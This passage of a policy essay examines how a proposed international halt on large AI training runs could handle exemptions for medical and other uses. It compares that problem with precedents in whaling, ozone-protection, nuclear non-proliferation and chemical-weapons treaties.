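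There is a good legal reason for such a harsh rule. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that the law has to act before the harm occurs, and that fields such as product safety and export control already attach liability to risky "precursor states" instead of outcomes or intent. An inspector can count FLOP much more reliably than she can establish what a company's executives intended. Under the MIRI draft, a developer can therefore cite purpose to get permission before a run, but not as a defence afterwards. Honest developers can accept this if they get a fair decision in reasonable time.

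### The director-general and the two vetoes

A small group would make that decision. The draft's Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China. It appoints the director-general to a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall him or her at any time. Either country can veto the technical body's decisions, so a carve-out needs the director-general's support and no veto from either government.

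The director-general can make thirty-day emergency changes to the FLOP limits, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, but not to carve-outs. If an exempt medical run started to look dangerous, the quickest remedy would probably be for the technical body to use its separate power to pause a training run or a whole class of runs.

Other countries have much less say. They can raise complaints, recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council doesn't have to adopt their recommendations. If China vetoed a carve-out that an Indian hospital group needed, India could complain to the Council, but China has a veto there.

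The default rule also matters a good deal while the authority is deciding. Under a banned-unless-approved rule the run waits, and under an allowed-unless-banned rule it goes ahead. The draft uses both. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP unless they get a carve-out, and allows application research unless the research falls into a restricted category. But any run above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on the technical body's whitelist. A radiology laboratory could therefore lawfully invent a better way to train models that read scans, but have to wait for the technical body to list the method before using it in a run that large.

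Scher's 2026 paper supports the stricter default in a related case, the choice of which models monitored chips may run. Because nobody can reliably rule out that a model could do restricted research, he thinks this difficulty favours a list of approved models over a list of forbidden ones. The same reasoning applies to large training runs, because an inspector who finds no hidden purpose hasn't shown that there isn't one. But under this default every slow decision hurts patients and scientists, so a deadline for decisions would matter almost as much as the default.

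Whoever holds the power to exempt will come under pressure to use it. Regulators sometimes end up serving the industry they regulate, which economists call capture, and exemptions are especially vulnerable to it. The people best qualified to judge whether a driving model needs 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP mostly work for companies that build driving models. Those companies know what an exemption is worth to them, while the risk is spread over everyone else. A director-general who can exempt any activity they consider "safe" has no written standard to cite when refusing a well-connected applicant.

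The two vetoes offer some protection, because China has little reason to do favours for American companies. Suppose each government would mistake a disguised general-purpose run for a medical one 20 percent of the time. If they judge independently, both would make the mistake 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If each approves 90 percent of genuine medical runs, both approve 81 percent. Anyone who fears extinction could reasonably accept losing a few more good projects to stop most of the disguised ones.

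But rivals may not judge independently, or even honestly. Washington could block a Chinese drug-discovery model to protect an American competitor, which would lower the 81 percent figure. Or the two governments could trade approvals, each letting the other's favourite project through, and then the second check would add very little. The draft has no obvious remedy for either problem, and no court or independent panel to rule that an approval or refusal was unreasonable.

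Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have long exempted peaceful purposes, but two environmental agreements offer simpler examples of outsiders judging an exemption. Under one, a court decided whether a government's stated purpose was good enough. Under the other, experts reviewed short-term exemptions.

### Whaling for scientific research

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. But the 1946 whaling convention already let any government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it thought fit, and they could sell the meat. The Commission's Scientific Committee reviewed proposed permits but could only comment on them.

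Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium in 1986 and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. That programme, JARPA, killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. Its successor, JARPA II, began in 2005 with annual targets of 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia took Japan to court in 2010, arguing that JARPA II wasn't research within the meaning of the exemption.

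In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice applied a two-part test. It considered whether Japan's whaling programme involved scientific research, and then whether the programme's design and implementation were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". The court declined to define scientific research or to rule on how valuable Japan's objectives were.

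The judges also avoided having to determine officials' motives. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary subcommittee that the programme was necessary "to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat". The judges noted the remark, but held that officials' having motives besides research didn't disqualify a programme. The research aims alone had to justify the scale of the killing. Japan could sell meat to help pay for the research, but it couldn't kill extra whales to raise the money.

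This approach carries over to AI quite well. A treaty body could require a developer's stated medical aim to justify the whole run, and refuse to let the developer train a larger model so that sales of other services could fund the medical work. Most of the evidence that the judges used has a counterpart in a training run:

| What the judges examined | What they found in JARPA II | Counterpart in an exempt training run |
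|---|---|---|
| Scale | About twice as many minke whales as the earlier programme, with little explanation | FLOP requested, compared with what smaller runs suggest the task needs |
| Alternatives | No studies of whether non-lethal methods could replace some killing | Whether a smaller model or narrower data would do |
| Plan and practice | No humpbacks and 18 fin whales in seven seasons, with targets unchanged | Whether the code and data match the approved plan |
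| Results | Two peer-reviewed papers | Whether doctors or scientists use the model |
| Duration | No end date | When the permission ends |

The gap between planned and actual catches particularly damaged Japan's case. Its ships caught 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13. Japan blamed the smaller catches on a fire aboard its main ship in 2006–07 and later sabotage by anti-whaling activists, though the judges found it hard to tell how much the sabotage had contributed. Japan also argued that smaller catches could still produce useful results if the research took longer or accepted less accuracy. The judges thought this argument made it harder to believe that the programme had ever needed 850 whales. Similarly, a developer who stopped a medical training run at a fifth of the planned FLOP and was happy with the model would have trouble defending the original request.

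By 2014 JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales. The two papers used data from nine of them, and neither addressed the programme's objectives. The International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to four, that the permits fell outside the exemption, and ordered Japan to revoke them and issue no more for JARPA II. The programme failed the purpose test even though the judges found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met the convention's requirements for submitting its proposal.

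*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* argues that evaluating a research plan was the Scientific Committee's job, not the Court's, and that it was inconsistent to call the programme scientific research and then deny that the permits were for purposes of scientific research. The first objection has some force for AI, since judges would need a lot of technical help to decide how many FLOP a protein model needs. But the Scientific Committee could only comment on the programme and had not stopped it. The second objection is weaker, because a company can do real medical research in a training run ten times larger than the research requires, and a treaty should address the excess.

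Japan's spokesman soon said the country would comply, according to East Asia Forum's *Why whaling will remain a thorny issue for Australia Japan relations* (2014). Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. But in October 2015 it stopped accepting the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine living resources. A few weeks later its ships returned to the Antarctic under a redesigned programme, with a target of 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 Japan left the Whaling Commission, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The ruling reduced the killing, but Japan could still redesign its programme, keep similar disputes out of the Court and eventually leave the agreement.

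An AI exemption would need a much faster judge. More than eight years passed between the launch of JARPA II and the ruling, while a large training run can finish in a few months. The authority would have to examine scale and alternatives before training began, as MIRI's draft would allow. Someone other than the developer's own government would also have to take part.

Even a fast and independent judge would face a problem that the whaling case didn't have. The harm in whaling was the number of whales killed, so limiting a programme to the size its research required also limited the harm to what the research required. A training run can be no larger than a medical aim requires and still produce a general-purpose model. A company building a system to do everything a family doctor does can honestly argue that the model needs fluent language, broad knowledge and the ability to plan. That run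 would pass the whaling test. A treaty would also have to limit which aims qualify, for instance by exempting scan reading but not general medical practice.

### Exemptions that expire

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but they can exempt "essential" uses. In 1992 they defined a use as essential if it has no feasible alternative and is either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. The best-known case was the asthma inhaler, which used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to propel the drug. Companies gradually developed inhalers without CFCs, and the last CFC models left the American market at the end of 2013.

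Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, was a harder case. Developed countries agreed to stop using it by 2005, except for "critical" uses. Under criteria from 1997, a government seeking an exemption had to show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. It also had to show that users were limiting emissions and that someone was working on substitutes.

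Each request covered a particular use, a quantity and a year. A committee of technical experts reviewed the requests, and the member states made the final decision, usually for a year or two ahead. The United States received by far the largest exemptions:

| Year | US critical-use exemption (tonnes) | Share of 1991 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,550 | 37% |
| 2007 | 6,750 | 26% |
| 2009 | 4,260 | 17% |
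| 2011 | 2,060 | 8% |
| 2013 | 560 | 2% |
| 2016 | 235 | 0.9% |

The exemption process began badly. In 2003 and 2004, before the planned phase-out of methyl bromide, developed countries had to keep production and imports to 30 percent of the baseline. The American exemption for 2005 exceeded that 30 percent, with stockpiles covering the difference. Governments couldn't agree on the first requests at their regular meeting in 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting in March 2004. Expert review clearly didn't keep politics out. But the American exemption then fell by an average of about 29 percent a year, and after 2016 the United States stopped requesting one.

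Better substitutes explain much of that decline, so the review process doesn't account for all of it. A second exemption for the same gas offers a rough comparison. The protocol lets exporters and border authorities use methyl bromide to fumigate goods such as timber and grain for quarantine and pre-shipment, without a cap or yearly approval. This use has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide. Quarantine treatments may be harder to replace, but nobody has much reason to try when the exemption never comes up for renewal.

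An AI carve-out could borrow the expiry date and the burden of proof. A treaty might let self-driving companies train models of up to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for two years. The permission would then lapse unless the companies showed that smaller or narrower models still couldn't do the job. The exemption would shrink as domain-specific methods improved. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, a carve-out could continue until someone acted to end it.

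The quantities would be harder to borrow. A tonne of methyl bromide released in Florida does about as much damage to the ozone layer as a tonne released in Spain, so a national total is a fair measure of harm. Total training computation is not, because one model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would probably be much more capable than any of five models trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. An AI exemption would therefore need a ceiling for each run and a rule against combining runs on the same model.

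### Models that outlast their permission

A finished model still exists after permission for its training run ends. By contrast, the gas a farmer uses to fumigate a field is gone after use, and a court order revoking a whaling permit saves the next season's whales. Evo 2's 40 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 80 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card, and a copy works as well as the original.

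Someone with a copy of a model can also change its purpose. Suppose a company trained a language model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP under a medical carve-out. Someone with the parameters could then use just under 10²² FLOP, about 0.2 percent of the original computation, to train it to write malicious software. The draft would require neither a report nor approval for that run. The extra training might not be enough to produce an expert hacker, but the medical purpose would no longer describe the model.

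An exemption for a model like that would have to restrict the model as well as its training. The developer could keep the parameters in a monitored data centre and let hospitals use the model remotely. Before anyone released a copy, evaluators could test how well it can be retrained for other tasks, though this would raise the same difficulties as other capability tests. These conditions would be a nuisance for hospitals with poor connections and a serious loss for biologists who download models such as Evo 2 and adapt them to their own experiments. The conditions could depend on the model's design, since a tumour detector that can produce only outlines might not need them.

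## What happened to peaceful-purpose exemptions in nuclear agreements?

Nuclear treaties are a closer precedent for an AI halt than the rules on whaling and fumigation, because they exempt peaceful uses of a technology that can also destroy cities. Badly run exemptions for whaling and fumigation were tolerable because those activities do limited damage.

The main agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Under Article II, every other member gives up "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". Article IV protects all members' "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits them to sharing equipment, materials and know-how as fully as possible (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*).

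The right doesn't cover work towards a bomb, because members must exercise it in conformity with Articles I and II. But the article doesn't list which activities count as peaceful. Iran interprets the right as including uranium enrichment, while American governments have usually denied that a right to enrich exists.

### Counting material instead of judging motives

Article III requires non-nuclear members to accept safeguards, which are inspections and bookkeeping by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Safeguards must also not hamper members' economic development. The system therefore tracks uranium and plutonium and mostly does not assess motives. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, analysts who work out how a country could get material for a bomb make no judgement about whether it intends to.

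The glossary's definition of diversion covers removing material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". A government that can't account for missing uranium can therefore be accused of diversion even if nobody can prove it wanted a bomb. MIRI's draft treaty similarly assumes a bad purpose, but a government under safeguards can clear itself by presenting the missing uranium.

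Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched from 20 percent, a line that goes back to the 1950s. For each material it also sets a "significant quantity", an amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded":

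| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds |
| Uranium, 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds |
| Uranium, under 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The times assume that a country has already built and tested everything else it needs. They help determine how often inspectors come, which is normally every month for highly enriched uranium.

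A sharp threshold can result in almost identical materials being counted very differently. At 20 percent enrichment, 125 kilograms of uranium make up one significant quantity, but at 19.9 percent it takes 377 kilograms, about three times as much.

Experts also dispute the IAEA's figures for significant quantities. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that a significant quantity is not the minimum needed to build a bomb, though people often think it is. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes an earlier proposal to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight.

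The 20 percent line also has critics. A 2024 paper in *Science* found that some uranium below it can be used directly in a weapon, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024). In its *Open letter to Science*, the American Nuclear Society was unconvinced and objected to the idea of the United States lowering the line on its own.

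The IAEA has nevertheless kept its main uranium values the same since 1980. Moore points out that halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money. Any change therefore becomes a political fight among the members who would pay for it.

### Most of the work comes before the line

About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. To reach 5 percent uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms. Removing another 105 brings it to 20 percent, and removing just 27 more brings it to 90 percent, which is weapons grade.

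Later atoms take more effort to remove than early ones, so engineers use a measure called separative work. They give uranium in which a fraction *x* is uranium-235 a value per kilogram of

V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

and calculate

separative work = *P* V(*p*) + *W* V(*w*) − *F* V(*f*)

where *P*, *W* and *F* are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and *p*, *w* and *f* are their fractions of uranium-235. The table applies this to a plant that starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste. Every row contains the same 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

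| Enrichment | Uranium | Separative work units | Share of the work to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 kg | 3,600 | 67% |
| 20% | 125 kg | 4,790 | 89% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 5,220 | 97% |
| 90% | 28 kg | 5,360 | 100% |

A country that makes ordinary power station fuel has done two-thirds of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, and one that makes research reactor fuel enriched to just under 20 percent has done almost nine-tenths. The NPT does not forbid either if the purpose is peaceful.

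Governments have also exceeded enrichment limits to meet peaceful needs. The United States at first planned to export only uranium enriched to below 20 percent. But in the 1960s it shipped weapons-grade uranium to several countries because more powerful research reactors needed better fuel.

### Peaceful nuclear explosions

When governments negotiated the NPT, American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. The American programme, Plowshare, carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973, one of which left a crater 390 metres wide in Nevada. The Soviet Union had set off more than 120 explosions for civilian purposes by 1988, including a few to seal burning gas wells.

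Article II of the NPT bans non-nuclear members from having any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose, but Article V promises them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. A nuclear-weapon state would supply the explosion under international observation and couldn't charge for research and development, but no country ever received one.

India used a different exemption. It had refused to sign the NPT, but Canada had supplied it with a research reactor and the United States with heavy water, both for peaceful use. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The supply agreements didn't define "peaceful". Canada had warned that it would not accept an explosion as peaceful, but India disagreed. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, acknowledged that the device had been a bomb.

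Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. Exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines require buyers to promise not to use what they import for any nuclear explosive. That closed the gap for later buyers, but India already had the reactor and the knowledge, and it tested weapons openly in 1998.

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty left peaceful explosions for later talks. Without a limit on those, either side could have tested a larger warhead and claimed that the explosion was for a peaceful purpose, such as digging a canal.

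The 1976 US-Soviet treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions limits each explosion to 150 kilotons, the same cap that applies to weapons tests. A group of explosions may total up to 1,500 kilotons if the other side can measure each one separately, and the other side may send observers if the total exceeds 150 kilotons. Tests to develop a new explosive for peaceful use count as weapons tests.

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty makes no exemption for peaceful explosions and prohibits any "nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". China had wanted an exemption but settled for a clause that lets a future conference reconsider the matter, but only by consensus. The treaty has not entered into force, though no government has carried out a nuclear explosion it described as peaceful since 1988.

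Governments closed the exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions by ignoring purpose. They first capped peaceful and military explosions at the same size, then banned both. They gave up little, because although the US Plowshare program had released natural gas from rock, the gas was slightly radioactive and nobody wanted to buy it. A halt on AI training that ignored purpose would give up protein models and models that read medical scans, which people already use.

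### Submarine fuel

Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans only nuclear explosives, and Article III applies safeguards only to peaceful activities. Submarine reactors are military but don't explode, so neither article covers them. Under paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, a government may therefore withdraw nuclear material from safeguards to power a submarine.

The government must first promise that the material won't go into weapons while it is exempt. It must also agree with the IAEA on an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, when safeguards will stop and resume. The agency reports the arrangement to its 35-country Board of Governors. Until safeguards resume, the IAEA relies largely on the government's promise, and the uranium may be weapons-grade.

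No country used the clause for decades. Canada considered using it for nuclear submarines in the 1980s but cancelled them in 1989. In 2021 Australia announced a plan to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. It intends to buy at least three from the United States, starting in the early 2030s, and later to build its own. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Outside estimates put the amount in each at roughly 200 kilograms or more, which is at least seven significant quantities.

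The design of Australia's submarines makes it harder to divert their uranium to weapons. Australia is to receive the reactors as sealed units that need no refuelling during the submarine's life. Removing the uranium would disable an expensive submarine and would be hard to hide. Australia has also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and in 2023 it opened talks with the IAEA on what inspectors could still check. China objects to nuclear-weapon states giving weapons-grade material to a country without nuclear weapons.

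Australia's arrangement matters mainly because other countries could ask for the same terms. Brazil is planning a nuclear submarine and, unlike Australia, enriches its own uranium. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to build naval reactors. Paragraph 14 applies equally to a close American ally and to a government the IAEA distrusts, and it still sets no limit on quantity or enrichment.

### Iran's enrichment

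Iran's case tests Article IV itself. Iran has always described its nuclear programme as peaceful, but the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. A 2015 agreement with six powers added limits that the NPT lacks, capping enrichment at 3.67 percent and the enriched uranium stockpile at 300 kilograms for fifteen years. The United States withdrew in 2018. Iran resumed enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and began enriching to 60 percent that April.

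By 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). No other non-nuclear member of the NPT has produced and accumulated uranium at that level. The stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran also had 6,024 kilograms enriched to at most 5 percent. That stock may have contained up to 301 kilograms of uranium-235, but it counts as only four significant quantities because it is much further from weapons grade.

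A country in a hurry could leave more uranium-235 in the waste during the last step. Starting from 49 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, it could make a significant quantity at 90 percent with about 62 separative work units, or 1 percent of the total work. This might take a few weeks with working centrifuges.

Iran said it needed its 60 percent enriched uranium for medical isotopes. Judges applying the test from the Antarctic whaling case would have asked whether the amount was reasonable for that aim. World production of medical isotopes used to take some 40 to 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, so Iran had enough for several years of global production. But nobody is responsible for applying such a test. Under the NPT, inspectors check whether declared material is still where it should be, and a government doesn't have to justify the size of its stock.

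The open stockpile therefore broke no limit in the treaty. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, but for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. That day Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but had to cancel when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

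Iran suspended cooperation by law in July. It agreed on new inspection procedures in September, then cancelled them on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held talks. In June the two governments signed a preliminary deal. The draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). In November, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran still refused to send the uranium abroad.

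On 9 September the IAEA board voted 23–3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against the move and can veto any Security Council action, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls a response unlikely.

As of its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has let inspectors into some undamaged sites since the 2025 bombing, but none of the bombed ones. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that since the attacks of February 2026 inspectors have seen only the Bushehr power station, most recently in September. The 440.9 kilograms is still the newest figure, and the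 IAEA and Western governments believed in February that most of it was intact, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit, but that talks can't go ahead under threat of attack. It also argues that inspectors' findings could reach the United States and help plan further strikes, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that the IAEA had lost track of the stockpile for 18 months and, citing its director general, that inspectors faced no technical obstacle to returning.

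Before the war, inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms in Iran's dangerous stockpile. Governments knew roughly how close Iran was to a weapon, but the treaty contained no agreed limit for them to enforce before the last step. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, which may well have slowed that step, but it also caused the IAEA to lose track of the uranium.

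### The case for Article IV

Most of the NPT's approximately 185 non-nuclear members have kept to peaceful use. The IAEA's board has found only six of them in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran. Of the six, only North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, went on to build a bomb. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy warned in 1963 might have them in the 1970s.

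This record makes the exemption look somewhat more effective than it is. Most members have never had an enrichment plant or a stock of separated plutonium, and many rely on American protection. The harder cases are still fairly encouraging. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Brazil and Argentina have all enriched uranium under inspection without building weapons. Japan has over 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, more than a thousand significant quantities. It could probably build a bomb quite quickly, so the exemption there depends on Japan continuing not to want one.

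Some important countries probably would not have signed the treaty without Article IV. West Germany, Italy and Japan had growing nuclear industries and feared that the treaty would give the nuclear-weapon states a commercial advantage. During the negotiations, Mexico led a push to strengthen the treaty's promises of technical help. Even with those promises, Japan took six years to ratify.

The treaty's stricter rule on peaceful explosions suggests that refusing to exempt other peaceful uses might have kept more countries out. Brazil and Argentina wanted to keep the right to such explosions, which was one reason they didn't join until the 1990s. India also stayed out, though it had other objections, mainly that five countries could keep their bombs.

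Governments could also choose a partial exemption. In 1946 the United States proposed putting the most dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority and leaving safer ones to national governments, but the Soviet Union refused. The argument over how much to exempt continues. In July 2026 President Trump approved a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. Critics in the Arms Control Association's *Trump's Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal Compromises Essential Nonproliferation Guardrails* (2026) say the agreement could help Saudi Arabia obtain the technology for a bomb.

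### What carries over to training runs

Drafters could adapt the IAEA's conversion times to sort exempt models by how much more training would turn each one into a model that the halt forbids. A tumour detector that outputs only shapes would need a lot more, because it would have to learn language almost from scratch. A medical chatbot built on a general language model has already had most of the training it would need, much as uranium enriched to 60 percent has already had most of the enrichment needed for weapons-grade material. The chatbot would therefore need stricter conditions, even if its developer were honest.

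Nuclear safeguards also cover what the IAEA calls protracted diversion, in which a country removes small amounts of material that add up to a significant quantity. MIRI's draft limits each post-training run separately, so small runs could add up in the same way. A halt therefore needs to keep a running total across runs.

The numbers in a treaty may be very hard to change. Some of the IAEA's, such as the significant quantity, have stayed the same despite 46 years of criticism, partly because stricter ones would cost more to enforce. The FLOP limits in a halt would have to fall every year just to keep up with better algorithms. A drafter aware of the IAEA's experience would probably make these reductions automatic and require a vote to stop them.

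Countries can also have some of the benefits without the dangerous equipment. Iran's Bushehr reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, so it doesn't need an Iranian enrichment plant. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to encourage them to join. But the service promised in Article V never arrived, so a country asked to give up its own large training runs would have good reason to want the access first. A military exemption would carry the same risk as the submarine clause, since a government would want to keep inspectors away from the models it covered.

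Other parts of the nuclear system depend on physical properties that models lack. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment years after a plant made it. A finished model doesn't show how many FLOP went into it, so inspectors would need data centre records made during the run. A government that hands over a model's parameters may also have kept a copy, which it couldn't do with a kilogram of uranium.

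The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends partly on the designer's skill, which is one reason experts disagree about the significant quantity. But that amount doesn't fall by a factor of three or more each year, as the compute needed for a given AI capability may. Plants can also dilute enriched uranium with natural uranium, and anyone who wanted to return it to 60 percent would have to repeat much of the enrichment. Developers have no equally dependable way to remove an ability from a model while keeping the model useful.

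MIRI's draft allows the use of force as a last resort, but this would probably work even less well on AI than on nuclear programmes. Bombing a data centre before a training run finished could stop the model from being created. After the run, the parameters might already be on a drive somewhere else, and an attack could end the inspections that might have found them.

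## How do the chemical and biological weapons treaties judge purpose?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, defines a weapon by what its owner intends to do with it, because many poisons have ordinary uses. Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, but factories now use it to make plastics, and no government would agree to give it up. Nuclear inspectors, by comparison, can mostly count uranium without considering motives, because few people outside the nuclear industry need any. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the convention's inspections in 193 member states.

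### The purpose criterion

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, counts every toxic chemical and its precursors (the ingredients used to make it) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Lawyers call this rule the "general purpose criterion", a term unrelated to general-purpose AI. A chemical is toxic if its action on living things can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals.

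The article permits four kinds of purpose. The first is peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine. The second is protection, which includes testing gas masks. The third covers military uses that don't depend on poisoning anyone, such as rocket fuel, and the fourth is law enforcement.

The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", so an owner has to do more than name a permitted purpose. A small hospital can keep morphine for its patients, but a tonne of it would be hard to justify as a medical supply.

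The rule also covers substances that diplomats haven't thought of and common ones that would be impractical to restrict. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists because water companies use it as a disinfectant. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped cylinders of chlorine on towns, and under the rule that chlorine counted as a chemical weapon.

### Three lists and their quantities

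Inspectors can't check what every stock of chemicals is for, so the treaty adds three lists, called schedules, to guide inspections. The annex containing them, also published by OPCW, says the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Which schedule a chemical is on depends on how dangerous it is and how much industry needs it.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. A country may use them only for research, medicine or protection, and even for those purposes it may hold at most one tonne of them in total. It must make most of what it needs at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and companies make Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk.

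| Chemicals | Example | Declare above (per year) | Inspections above (per year) | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 g for research or medicine | Any declared facility | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2, most toxic chemicals | Amiton, a former pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
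| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

The last row is there because a factory that makes harmless organic chemicals may be able to switch to harmful ones. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a UK government guide for factories expecting a visit, says that such factories are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities". A plant has to declare production of 30 tonnes or more of unlisted chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are also found in many chemical weapons.

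### Thiodiglycol, for ink or for mustard gas

Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient in water-based inks, dyes and some resins, according to OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, and also a precursor of mustard gas. A printing company that uses 800 kilograms a year doesn't have to declare it. At 5 tonnes a year, the company must declare the amount and what it is for, and at 50 tonnes it can also expect an inspection of up to 96 hours.

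Suppose the company's ink is 5 percent thiodiglycol. Fifty tonnes of thiodiglycol should make 1,000 tonnes of ink. If the company's records show that it made 400 tonnes, it has used 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol, and the inspectors will want to see the other 30. They can check this without knowing what the company intended. But someone who buys 500 kilograms of thiodiglycol to make mustard gas has a chemical weapon by definition, even though that is half the amount a company would have to declare.

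A criminal case over sales made before the treaty shows how a court judges purpose without declarations. In the 1980s the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol, which Iraq used to make mustard gas during its war with Iran, according to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009). The Taipei Times (2005) reported that van Anraat said he thought the chemical was for the textile industry, and that some of his shipments carried labels such as "flame retardants". A Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009, more than twenty years after the gas attacks.

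His total was about a hundred times the amount that now makes a factory subject to inspection. If ink were 5 percent of the chemical, that total would have made 22,000 tons of ink. Under the Convention, prosecutors could also show that such a sale was illegal without disproving the story about textiles. Since 2000, the treaty has banned members from sending Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside it, whatever the buyer wants them for, and Iraq didn't join until 2009.

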